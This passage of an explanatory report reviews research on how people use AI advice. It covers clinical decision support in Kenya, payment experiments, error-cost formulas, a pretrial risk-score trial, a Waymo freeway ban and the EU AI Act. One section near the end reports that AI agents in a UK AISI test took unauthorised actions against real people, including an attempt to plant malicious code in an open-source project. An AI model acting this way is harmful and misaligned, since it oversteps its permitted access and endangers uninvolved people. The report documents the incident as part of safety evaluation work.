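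Another possible explanation is that experts grew impatient with the AI that always advised, because on two of the middle decisions it recommended an alternative even to those who had already chosen well. But the researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, which counts against this explanation.

The participants were members of the public who felt confident about money, so physicians may react differently. Because the advice was always sound, the experiment cannot show whether gaps in the advice would also make experts more willing to accept bad recommendations. A hospital would need to know that before withholding advice to make staff more receptive.

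### Coaching at Penda Health

Penda designed AI Consult to spare clinicians unnecessary advice. The tool interrupts them only for serious concerns and lets them choose whether to open milder warnings. Its users are clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and who provide most of Kenya's primary care.

In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically with a fixed prompt, one of the remedies Goh and colleagues had suggested. Clinicians no longer needed skill in prompting, but they still had to act on the alerts.

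Initial training was not enough to get clinicians to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool had been trained but not actively coached, and they left serious alerts unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally good and began coaching.

Each clinic had a "peer champion", a high-performing clinician who helped colleagues use the tool. In staff education sessions, clinical leaders discussed real visits in which acting on an alert had improved care. Many clinicians were surprised by how they ranked against their colleagues. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had already gone to collect their medicines by the time an alert appeared.

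The next table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error than clinicians without it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
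| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

All four reductions except the one for choosing tests grew after coaching began. Some of the growth may be due to the faster software, which cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. Speed matters because clinicians find it awkward to reverse a plan after explaining it to the patient.

Coaching also helped some clinicians more than others. Those who were already good at resolving alerts improved until they left almost none unresolved. Those who left the most unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged. A hospital that tracked only the average would miss this group.

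Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts as well. The share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a serious concern fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Some may have learned mainly to write notes that satisfied the software, but independent physicians also found fewer errors in the alerted group's visits.

Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which she "would have missed on any other day". She had heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool works from what clinicians type and cannot detect chest sounds, so catching the defect still depended on her skill.

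The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after that study ended. It used almost the same tool but added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to follow the advice. It has two drawbacks as a test of coaching. Penda's regular audits, peer review and performance feedback continued in both groups, so clinicians without the tool still had support. Many of them had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, since the chain employed only a little over 100 clinical officers. Anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

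The tool did not detectably change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever. They prescribed them to 76% of feverish patients in the tool group and 79% in the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this habit may be too ingrained for the tool to change, though there may also have been too few feverish patients to detect an effect.

The trial does not show whether newer clinicians benefited more than experienced ones. The researchers adjusted one analysis for years since qualification and time at Penda, but they planned subgroup comparisons only by the patient's age, the type of illness and the time of the visit.

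## Whether people use AI more carefully when they have something to lose

People who could check an AI's advice may not bother if a mistake has no consequences for them. Participants in the British headache trial were only imagining their symptoms. If people check more carefully when they have something to lose, experiments like that one exaggerate how often people follow bad advice in real life. Researchers have tested this by paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones. Money usually makes people think longer or follow the AI less, but on its own it has not reliably made them better at telling good advice from bad.

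### Advice that was nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

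They wanted wrong advice because it is hard to tell why people follow good advice. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of knowing an answer and the model has a 90% chance. Someone who stops saying "I don't know" and copies the model is delegating sensibly, but blind deference would look the same. When the advice is nearly always wrong, copying it makes people less accurate, so sensible delegation to a better-informed model cannot explain a fall in "I don't know" answers.

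In Study 1a, participants withheld 36% of their answers without AI and 6% with it. The live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers used recorded AI answers in Study 1b. In that study, participants withheld 44% of their answers without AI and 3% with it.

The advice also led some participants to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have been right. Among participants with no money at stake in the three later experiments, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. But average confidence rose with AI, from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, in Study 2, the only study that measured it.

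A few of the recorded answers counted as correct under the scoring rules. One of the three answers about a cartoon turtle called it green, which the researchers accepted. One answer about the football team described a white uniform with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white". Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored roughly 6% to 11%. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, participants with nothing at stake scored 7%, about what copying alone would produce.

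These results show that deferring to the model hurt participants, but they don't show that it was unreasonable. Participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail, and some may have found chatbots reliable on film trivia before. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

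### When declining is the better choice

Studies 2, 3 and 4 added money for half of the participants. They won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If p is a person's chance of being right, the average gain from answering, in cents, is:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only when p is above one half. Someone who cares only about the money should therefore decline whenever their chance of being right is below one half. With a gain of G for a right answer and a loss of L for a wrong one, answering pays when:

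p > L / (G + L)

If a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 90, answering would beat declining, on average, only when the chance of being right was above 90%. With equal gains and losses, the threshold would be 50%, and multiplying both sums by ten would not change it. Larger stakes are a reason to decline more often only if the loss grows by a larger factor than the gain. If both grow by the same factor, misjudging one's chances becomes more expensive.

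### What ten cents changed

Study 3 reminded participants of the payment rule at every question.

| | Answers withheld | Answers correct | Requests for advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 32% | 28% | – |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 2% | 11% | 5.27 |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 4.53 |

People with AI were more careful when they had money at stake. They asked for advice less often, withheld answers more often and got more answers right. But they still withheld far fewer answers than people who had no AI and nothing at stake. Showing the advice automatically in Study 4 made little difference. Participants with money at stake withheld 39% of answers without AI and 7% with it.

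In Study 3, participants with AI and money at stake gave right answers 16% of the time and wrong ones 76% of the time. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without AI. Both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

People seem to have erred mostly in estimating their chances of being right, rather than in responding to the money. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they really had a 73.5% chance of being right, answering would have been the correct choice. A payment rewards people for applying the threshold but gives them no information about whether the AI is right. Even so, people did not follow the threshold closely. Without AI, their average confidence was 37.7 when money was at stake, yet they withheld only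 21% of answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but none of the three experiments found this interaction. In Study 3, money raised withholding by 8.9 percentage points without AI and by 6.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with AI weakening the effect by as much as 11 points. In relative terms, the effect was larger with AI. Money more than quadrupled withholding with AI and raised it by about 28% without AI. The relative increase with AI was so large mainly because withholding started near zero.

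In Studies 3 and 4, money improved accuracy only for people who had AI, probably because they could improve by ignoring wrong advice, while the others didn't know the answers. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from using a search engine.

### Payment combined with feedback

People may need to learn that an AI makes mistakes before they can guard against them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. The researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting its answers uncritically.

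One of their three experiments had 450 participants. Half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither payment nor feedback. The first two rows below cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
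| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants with payment and feedback became better at telling right advice from wrong, rejecting wrong advice twice as often and accepting right advice slightly more often. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and the gap in accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong narrowed only from 37.8 percentage points to 35.5.

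People improved most when they worked without the chatbot, so much of the improvement may have come from working harder on the puzzles. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback, because learning that the chatbot had just been wrong is a reason to distrust it even if no money is involved. Shaw and Nave did not measure declining to answer, so people who doubted both the chatbot and themselves had no good way to express it.

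Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), which is part of the business school where they work. That claim is much broader than an experiment with short puzzles can support.

### Longer thinking without better decisions

Larger sums have not produced clearer improvements. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. They always earned $0.50 for a right answer, and for some reviews they also lost $0.80 for a wrong one.

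The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI gave no explanations, people who could lose money were slightly less likely to keep a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

Taking more care could have helped participants only a little on this task. People working alone classify these reviews correctly about 55% of the time, and the AI was right on only half of the reviews the researchers selected. Participants also had to choose one of two answers, so their best choice was always the one that seemed more likely, however large the penalty. A larger penalty could therefore only encourage them to think harder.

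In a smaller experiment, higher stakes apparently made people's reliance on AI worse. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. The disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50 for one group, while the other group had a life-threatening disease to diagnose and a promised bonus of £4.50. The higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

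The payment rules make this result more surprising. The AI was right on 70% of the cases, so copying it would have earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group, where any bonus required at least 60% accuracy, but nothing in the raised-stakes group, where it required at least 75%. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure.

That explanation is tentative. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, those in the low-stakes group kept their own answer in a median of 42% of cases, compared with 33% in the raised-stakes group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also rated the task about equally important, so the threatening description may not have made the decision feel more serious. The experiment is a reason to doubt that higher stakes always improve how people use AI,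 but it is too small to show that they usually make it worse.

### Paying people to use their own judgment

People may also follow an AI they believe is less accurate than they are, because doing so saves effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a comparison of payoffs. Let A be the AI's chance of being right, H the person's chance when working alone, and E what avoiding the effort is worth to the person. G and L are again the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one.

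Following the AI brings, on average, A × G − (1 − A) × L. Working alone brings H × G − (1 − H) × L − E. Following the AI therefore pays at least as well when:

A ≥ H − E / (G + L)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10, and the person would give up 2 cents to avoid thinking. The last term is then 2/20, or 10 percentage points, so someone with a 70% chance of being right would do at least as well by following an AI that is right 60% of the time. If the gain and loss were each a dollar, the term would shrink to 1 point. Unlike the threshold for declining, the threshold for following the AI changes when both sums rise together.

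The formula assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but cannot correct a false belief that the AI is right, which was probably the larger problem with the film questions.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for working alone would offset the cost of effort. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. The researchers compared three payment schemes with the same maximum payout:

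- an ordinary reward of 6p for every right answer
- a fixed bonus, with 3p for a right answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to work alone
- a targeted bonus, with 3p for a right answer and another 6p for working alone, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low

| | Ordinary reward | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
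| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus greatly reduced reliance without improving accuracy. Some participants exploited it by choosing to "work alone" and then entering the answer the AI had already shown them. The share of such matching answers was 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 17.3% with the ordinary reward. Some of them had probably reached the same answer themselves, so the share overstates the gaming, but several participants wrote that they had done it for the bonus.

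The targeted bonus helped most where people had something to add, but participants found it more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 under the ordinary reward. An employer might still prefer the targeted bonus when each decision needs to be right, though perhaps not when there is a long queue of work.

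Such a bonus depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. The researchers could use calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the AI is right. In the triage study, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so it would have been a poor basis for a bonus.

### Medical students and a penalty for over-prescribing

Fewer studies have tested people trained in the task. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) tested 120 medical students in China on 20 questions from a medical licensing exam. Each question had one right medicine, but students could choose two. They answered alone, then saw GPT-4's advice and answered again. Their choices also determined a donation to a charity for children with cancer, and this donation represented the patient's welfare.

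The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three payment schemes. The first paid 3 yuan per question whatever the answer. The second paid 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 for choosing two, right or wrong. The third paid 6 yuan for the right medicine alone, 4.5 for the right one plus a wrong one, 1.5 for a single wrong one and nothing for two wrong ones.

Under the third scheme, adding a second medicine had a cost, much like giving an uncertain answer about a film. If the first choice had a chance p of being right and the second a chance q, one medicine earned the student 1.5 + 4.5p on average and two earned 4.5(p + q). Adding the second therefore paid more only if q was above one third. The donations followed the same pattern, so the student's interest matched the patient's. Under the second scheme, adding another medicine always paid more.

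Before seeing the advice, students chose two medicines in 24% to 58% of cases, depending on the scheme. AI advice reduced this over-prescribing under every scheme, and the largest relative reduction, 62%, came under the scheme that penalised it. This fits the calculation, because advice that makes one medicine look likely lowers the estimated chance of the alternative, and only the third scheme rewarded students for acting on that change.

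About half of the students changed decisions in response to the advice under every payment scheme. The payments therefore seem to have affected how students used the advice more than whether they used it. GPT-4 was right on about 74% of such questions, so the experiment tests how well people use good advice more than how well they resist bad advice. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the questions a second time.

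### Time pressure

Professionals often have high stakes and little time. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles where the chatbot was available. But people followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). With the limit, people who rejected wrong advice were less likely to find the right answer themselves.

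Haduong and Smith also found that a 30-second limit made people less accurate and worse at using advice, particularly when the AI's explanations were in prose. People usually spent 30 seconds when there was no limit, but averaged 20 seconds with one. The deadline apparently made them rush even though it gave them their usual amount of time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the estimates had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been correct alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong advice from the AI. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts gave more weight to the AI's advice. Some estimates would probably have changed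 over two weeks anyway, so the 7% may overstate the AI's influence.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which fits the mammogram experiment, where experience gave partial protection. These results suggest that hospitals need to give staff time to check AI advice as well as a reason to check it.

### From small payments to doctors and judges

The effort formula suggests that experiments with small payments understate how careful professionals are. When the stakes are high, avoiding bad advice matters more than saving a minute. Professionals can also use their knowledge to check the advice, whereas someone asked about a film they haven't seen can only guess.

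But the work may also make checking harder. Holstein and colleagues point out that heavy caseloads in medicine and legal review make effort harder to spare, while pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment. A judge on a fixed salary loses no money by following a misleading risk score and may never learn that it was wrong. A ten-cent penalty also doesn't reproduce the blame or legal liability that judges and doctors can face, or the harm their errors do to other people.

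Professionals may also make the opposite mistake from the film participants by relying on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They could do worse if higher stakes made them trust their own judgment more.

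A direct test would pay some professionals for accuracy, with and without AI. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, a study plan in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, called for 250 radiologists to read about 17,000 cases. Half of the readings would include AI assistance and half would be paid for accuracy, in all four combinations. Comparing these would show whether payment changes how much radiologists gain from AI, apart from any general improvement in their work. The researchers would also need to analyze the AI's right and wrong predictions separately to find out whether payment made radiologists better at judging its advice.

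## How the cost of an error decides what is acceptable

A system that gets one answer in 50 wrong may be good enough to recommend films but far too unreliable to set drug doses, because a wrong dose can do much more harm than a bad recommendation. An error can do serious harm even when the person deciding has little at stake, as when a judge sets bail unnecessarily and a defendant who cannot pay it loses a job.

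### Four features of a failure

How much a failure matters depends on how severe it is, whether anyone can undo it, how soon someone notices it and whom it harms.

The cost of an error depends partly on its severity, but equally severe errors can differ in how far people can repair them. A shop can refund a customer whom its chatbot overcharged. A court can release a person it held by mistake, but it cannot give back the weeks in jail. An organisation can reasonably learn by trial and error when it can reverse the errors.

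A fault that nobody notices keeps causing errors. If a system makes 200 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, a fault found after one day has caused 4 errors, and one found after 30 days has caused 120. Some errors never come to light. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the police may record it, but if the judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, there is nothing to record. Anyone who judges a court by its visible failures will therefore tend to favour harsher decisions.

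How many errors an organisation accepts can depend on who is harmed, because it may count only its own losses. A company whose software rejects a good applicant usually loses little, since it can hire someone nearly as good, but the applicant misses out on the job. If the company considers only its own losses, it will accept more of these errors than the applicants would.

### When to act on a warning

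Suppose a system warns of a problem, and the probability that the problem is real is p. Let C1 be the cost of a false alarm and C2 the cost of a miss. Acting on the warning costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, because the action is wasted if there is no problem. Ignoring it costs p × C2. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Rearranging this gives the rule:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, acting on a warning makes sense only when the problem is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting makes sense at any probability above 1%. At exactly 1%, there would be 99 false alarms for every real problem, so acting on every warning would do as much harm as it prevents.

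Ordinary accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally, so it can rank systems wrongly when one kind of error does more harm than the other. A triage tool that sends many healthy people to hospital may be less accurate than one that misses a few emergencies, and still be the better choice.

The rule assigns no loss to correct decisions, assumes that acting prevents all of the harm, and needs a trustworthy value for p. It also treats each warning separately, but staff who have seen 99 false alarms in a row may ignore the next warning. That risk should be included in C1.

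### When human review pays

A second rule applies when a person checks an AI system's output. Review is worth its cost when:

p × r × C > H + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the AI's error rate, r is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, C is the cost of an uncaught error, and H is the cost of the review. The reviewer also spoils a share f of the correct outputs, at a cost of D each.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but introduces errors into 1% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 20 errors. The reviewer corrects 12 of them but adds about 10 new ones among the 980 correct outputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the new errors cancel most of the benefit of the corrections. The table gives the amounts per case for two sets of costs.

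| | C and D both $1,000 | C $50,000, D $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching errors | $12.00 | $600.00 |
| Lost by spoiling right outputs | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| Most the review can cost and still pay | $2.20 | $590.20 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. The second column might describe a radiologist who checks scans that an AI has called clear. In that case, an uncaught error is a missed bleed, and a spoiled output is an unnecessary extra scan.

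The same review can do more harm than good once the AI is more accurate. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and both kinds of error cost $1,000, the review saves $6.00 per case but loses $9.90, before counting the cost of the review itself. With the higher value of C, the review would still be worth up to $290.10 per case.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives real values for most of the formula, if we treat the physicians as reviewers of the answers from CORA, the AI system. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those (r = 34%). They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right (f = 10%). Their review would be worthwhile only if correcting one of CORA's errors were worth more than about 2.2 times as much as avoiding a wrong answer where CORA was right. Counting the physicians' time would raise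 that threshold.

Because the formula uses averages, it greatly overestimates the savings from a reviewer who catches 60% of errors but misses the most dangerous ones. The values of r and f can also change with the setting, for instance if reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare.

### A pretrial risk score in Wisconsin

Judges face the choice in the first rule when they decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a risk-scoring algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps them decide. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula combines these scores with other information to recommend either a signature bond, which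 is a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Across the 1,891 first arrests analyzed, the printout had almost no effect on the overall severity of decisions. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without it (75%) and 705 of 948 with it (74%).

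To find out whether the recommendations were too harsh, the researchers first had to consider what bail can achieve. They divided people into three groups. "Safe" people would cause no trouble whatever the judge decided, "preventable" cases would cause trouble only without sufficient bail, and "risky" people would cause trouble either way. The researchers then gave a bad outcome a cost of c0, a needlessly harsh decision a cost of c1, and a prevented bad outcome a value of 1. For a simple choice between cash bail and none, their formula favours bail when:

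(1 + c0) × preventable share > c1 × safe share

This is the first rule, with C1 = c1 and C2 = 1 + c0. Here p is the preventable share divided by the sum of the preventable and safe shares. Risky people are left out because bail does not change what they do. A risk score usually estimates a person's overall chance of causing trouble, which is therefore the wrong number to use.

For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of cases were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky, so p for the average person is 13 / 80, or about 16%. Bail for that person makes sense only if a preventable missed court date is more than about five times as harmful as needless bail. This is a rough figure because it treats all amounts of bail alike and individual risks differ. For violent crime, more than 90% of cases were safe, so a preventable crime would have to be more than nine times as harmful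 as needless bail, though a violent crime is also far more harmful than a missed hearing.

A case-by-case calculation gave a similar result. Unless a bad outcome was treated as much worse than a needlessly harsh decision, a signature bond was best for the vast majority of people, including most of those for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the judge's own decisions did better than the recommendations. A county that gives enough weight to preventing crime could still defend the recommendations, since the data cannot determine how much weight is right.

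The results were preliminary and used only the first year of cases. The analysis also assumed that the researchers had all the information that affected both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. But the judge sometimes heard about a person's job, family and ties to the area, which the researchers could not see. Cash bail is also a rough measure of detention, because some people pay it and go free.

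### Later analyses of the same trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The cash bail rates below are calculated from its counts.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
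| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

The judge became more lenient when the PSA recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate barely moved. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

It is hard to tell whether the changes were improvements, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives fewer of these people signature bonds after seeing the PSA, needless bail must have risen by the same amount. The researchers found no significant change in needless bail, in releases followed by trouble or in overall errors.

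The PSA did not decide any defendant's case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. In the version published in 2025, they treated needless bail as anywhere from a hundredth as bad to 100 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The judge was clearly better than the PSA alone when needless bail was treated as at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

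This supports the judge less strongly than the 2020 study did. Under the first rule, a ratio of 1.78 means setting bail only when the chance of a new crime is above 64%. Anyone who thinks a new crime is worse than needless bail falls in the unsettled range. The later method is more cautious because it does not assume that the researchers knew everything relevant that the judge knew. It also counts bail as correct for people who would offend either way, which the 2020 study did not do.

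Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to a language model, Meta's Llama 3, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. The model is now old, and it had none of the other information available in court.

Knowing the costs does not guarantee a better rule. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looked for a replacement for the PSA's rule under different costs of a violent crime relative to cash bail. It found none that would reliably improve on the original, mainly because the PSA's effects in the trial were small and uncertain. Small effects seem to be common. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

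Studies of bail decisions set the costs of errors in different ways. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) infers from magistrates' decisions the costs they seem to assign to a missed court date and to bail that a defendant cannot pay. Those may not be the costs magistrates should assign. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) instead takes its figures from an American cost-benefit analysis and lets them vary by defendant, so no single threshold applies to everyone. *Triage Score* (2026) adds separate costs for cash bail itself and for crimes that people commit while on bail, both of which the simple rule leaves out.

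### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Regulators can also accept a system in one setting and reject it in another. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways but let it keep running them on city streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

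CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two incidents behind the DMV's order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on one freeway, and on another a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

The first rule helps explain why a regulator might act before anyone is hurt. A needless ban makes some journeys longer, and the DMV can lift it once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. A car that drives into a construction crew at freeway speed could kill people who never chose to ride in it. Because deaths are so much worse than longer journeys, even a small probability of a fatal crash could justify a temporary ban.

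But a ban could also lead to deaths if the passengers switched to more dangerous human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the data run from 2021 to 2024 and come mostly from city streets, often with low speed limits. Highways usually have lower crash rates, so Waymo would need a lower crash rate there than on city streets just to match human drivers.

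Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers also varied between cities. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

The two settings differed in more than the harm a crash could cause. The DMV cited repeated failures in construction zones, which had continued after Waymo took corrective action in response to similar incidents in May, so its order reflected evidence about the probability of failure on freeways as well as the likely harm. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, who could take over if the system failed.

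### Permissions and the cost of a failure

The harm an AI agent can do depends partly on what its permissions let it access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents after giving them access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) identifies the most serious case as an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

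AISI said no harm resulted. In a sealed test environment, the same behaviour would have been worrying but could not have affected anyone outside. Internet access put the project's maintainer and users at risk, although they had no part in the test.

In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario with the model responsible, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When the model was asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful.

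In this scenario, failures became more harmful but no less likely, whereas a careful person would probably make fewer harmful choices as the harm became clearer. The testers therefore could not rely on the model's judgment to keep the risk down, but they could still limit the harm by restricting what the model could access. The finding covers one model in one scenario with safeguards turned off, and newer Claude models attacked less often.

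Tighter permissions also have drawbacks. AISI uses permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including how people might misuse them. A sealed test is safer but may miss abilities that appear only with real tools and websites. For an ordinary company, the choice is often easier, because an assistant that drafts emails can still be useful without permission to send them.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems by use

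The EU AI Act sets stricter rules where errors can do more harm, so many of its duties depend on how people use a system. It bans emotion-recognition software in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. Elsewhere it allows the software but classes it as high-risk, a category with stricter requirements, and organisations that use it must generally tell the people exposed to it. Similarly, when a shop uses a language model to answer customers, the main duty is to tell them they are dealing with AI. If an employer uses the same model to screen job applicants, it becomes part of a high-risk system.

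The list of high-risk uses, Annex III, also includes credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A European equivalent of the PSA would probably belong there. Another high-risk group covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the Annex III rules were due to start. The table combines the dates in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

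| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
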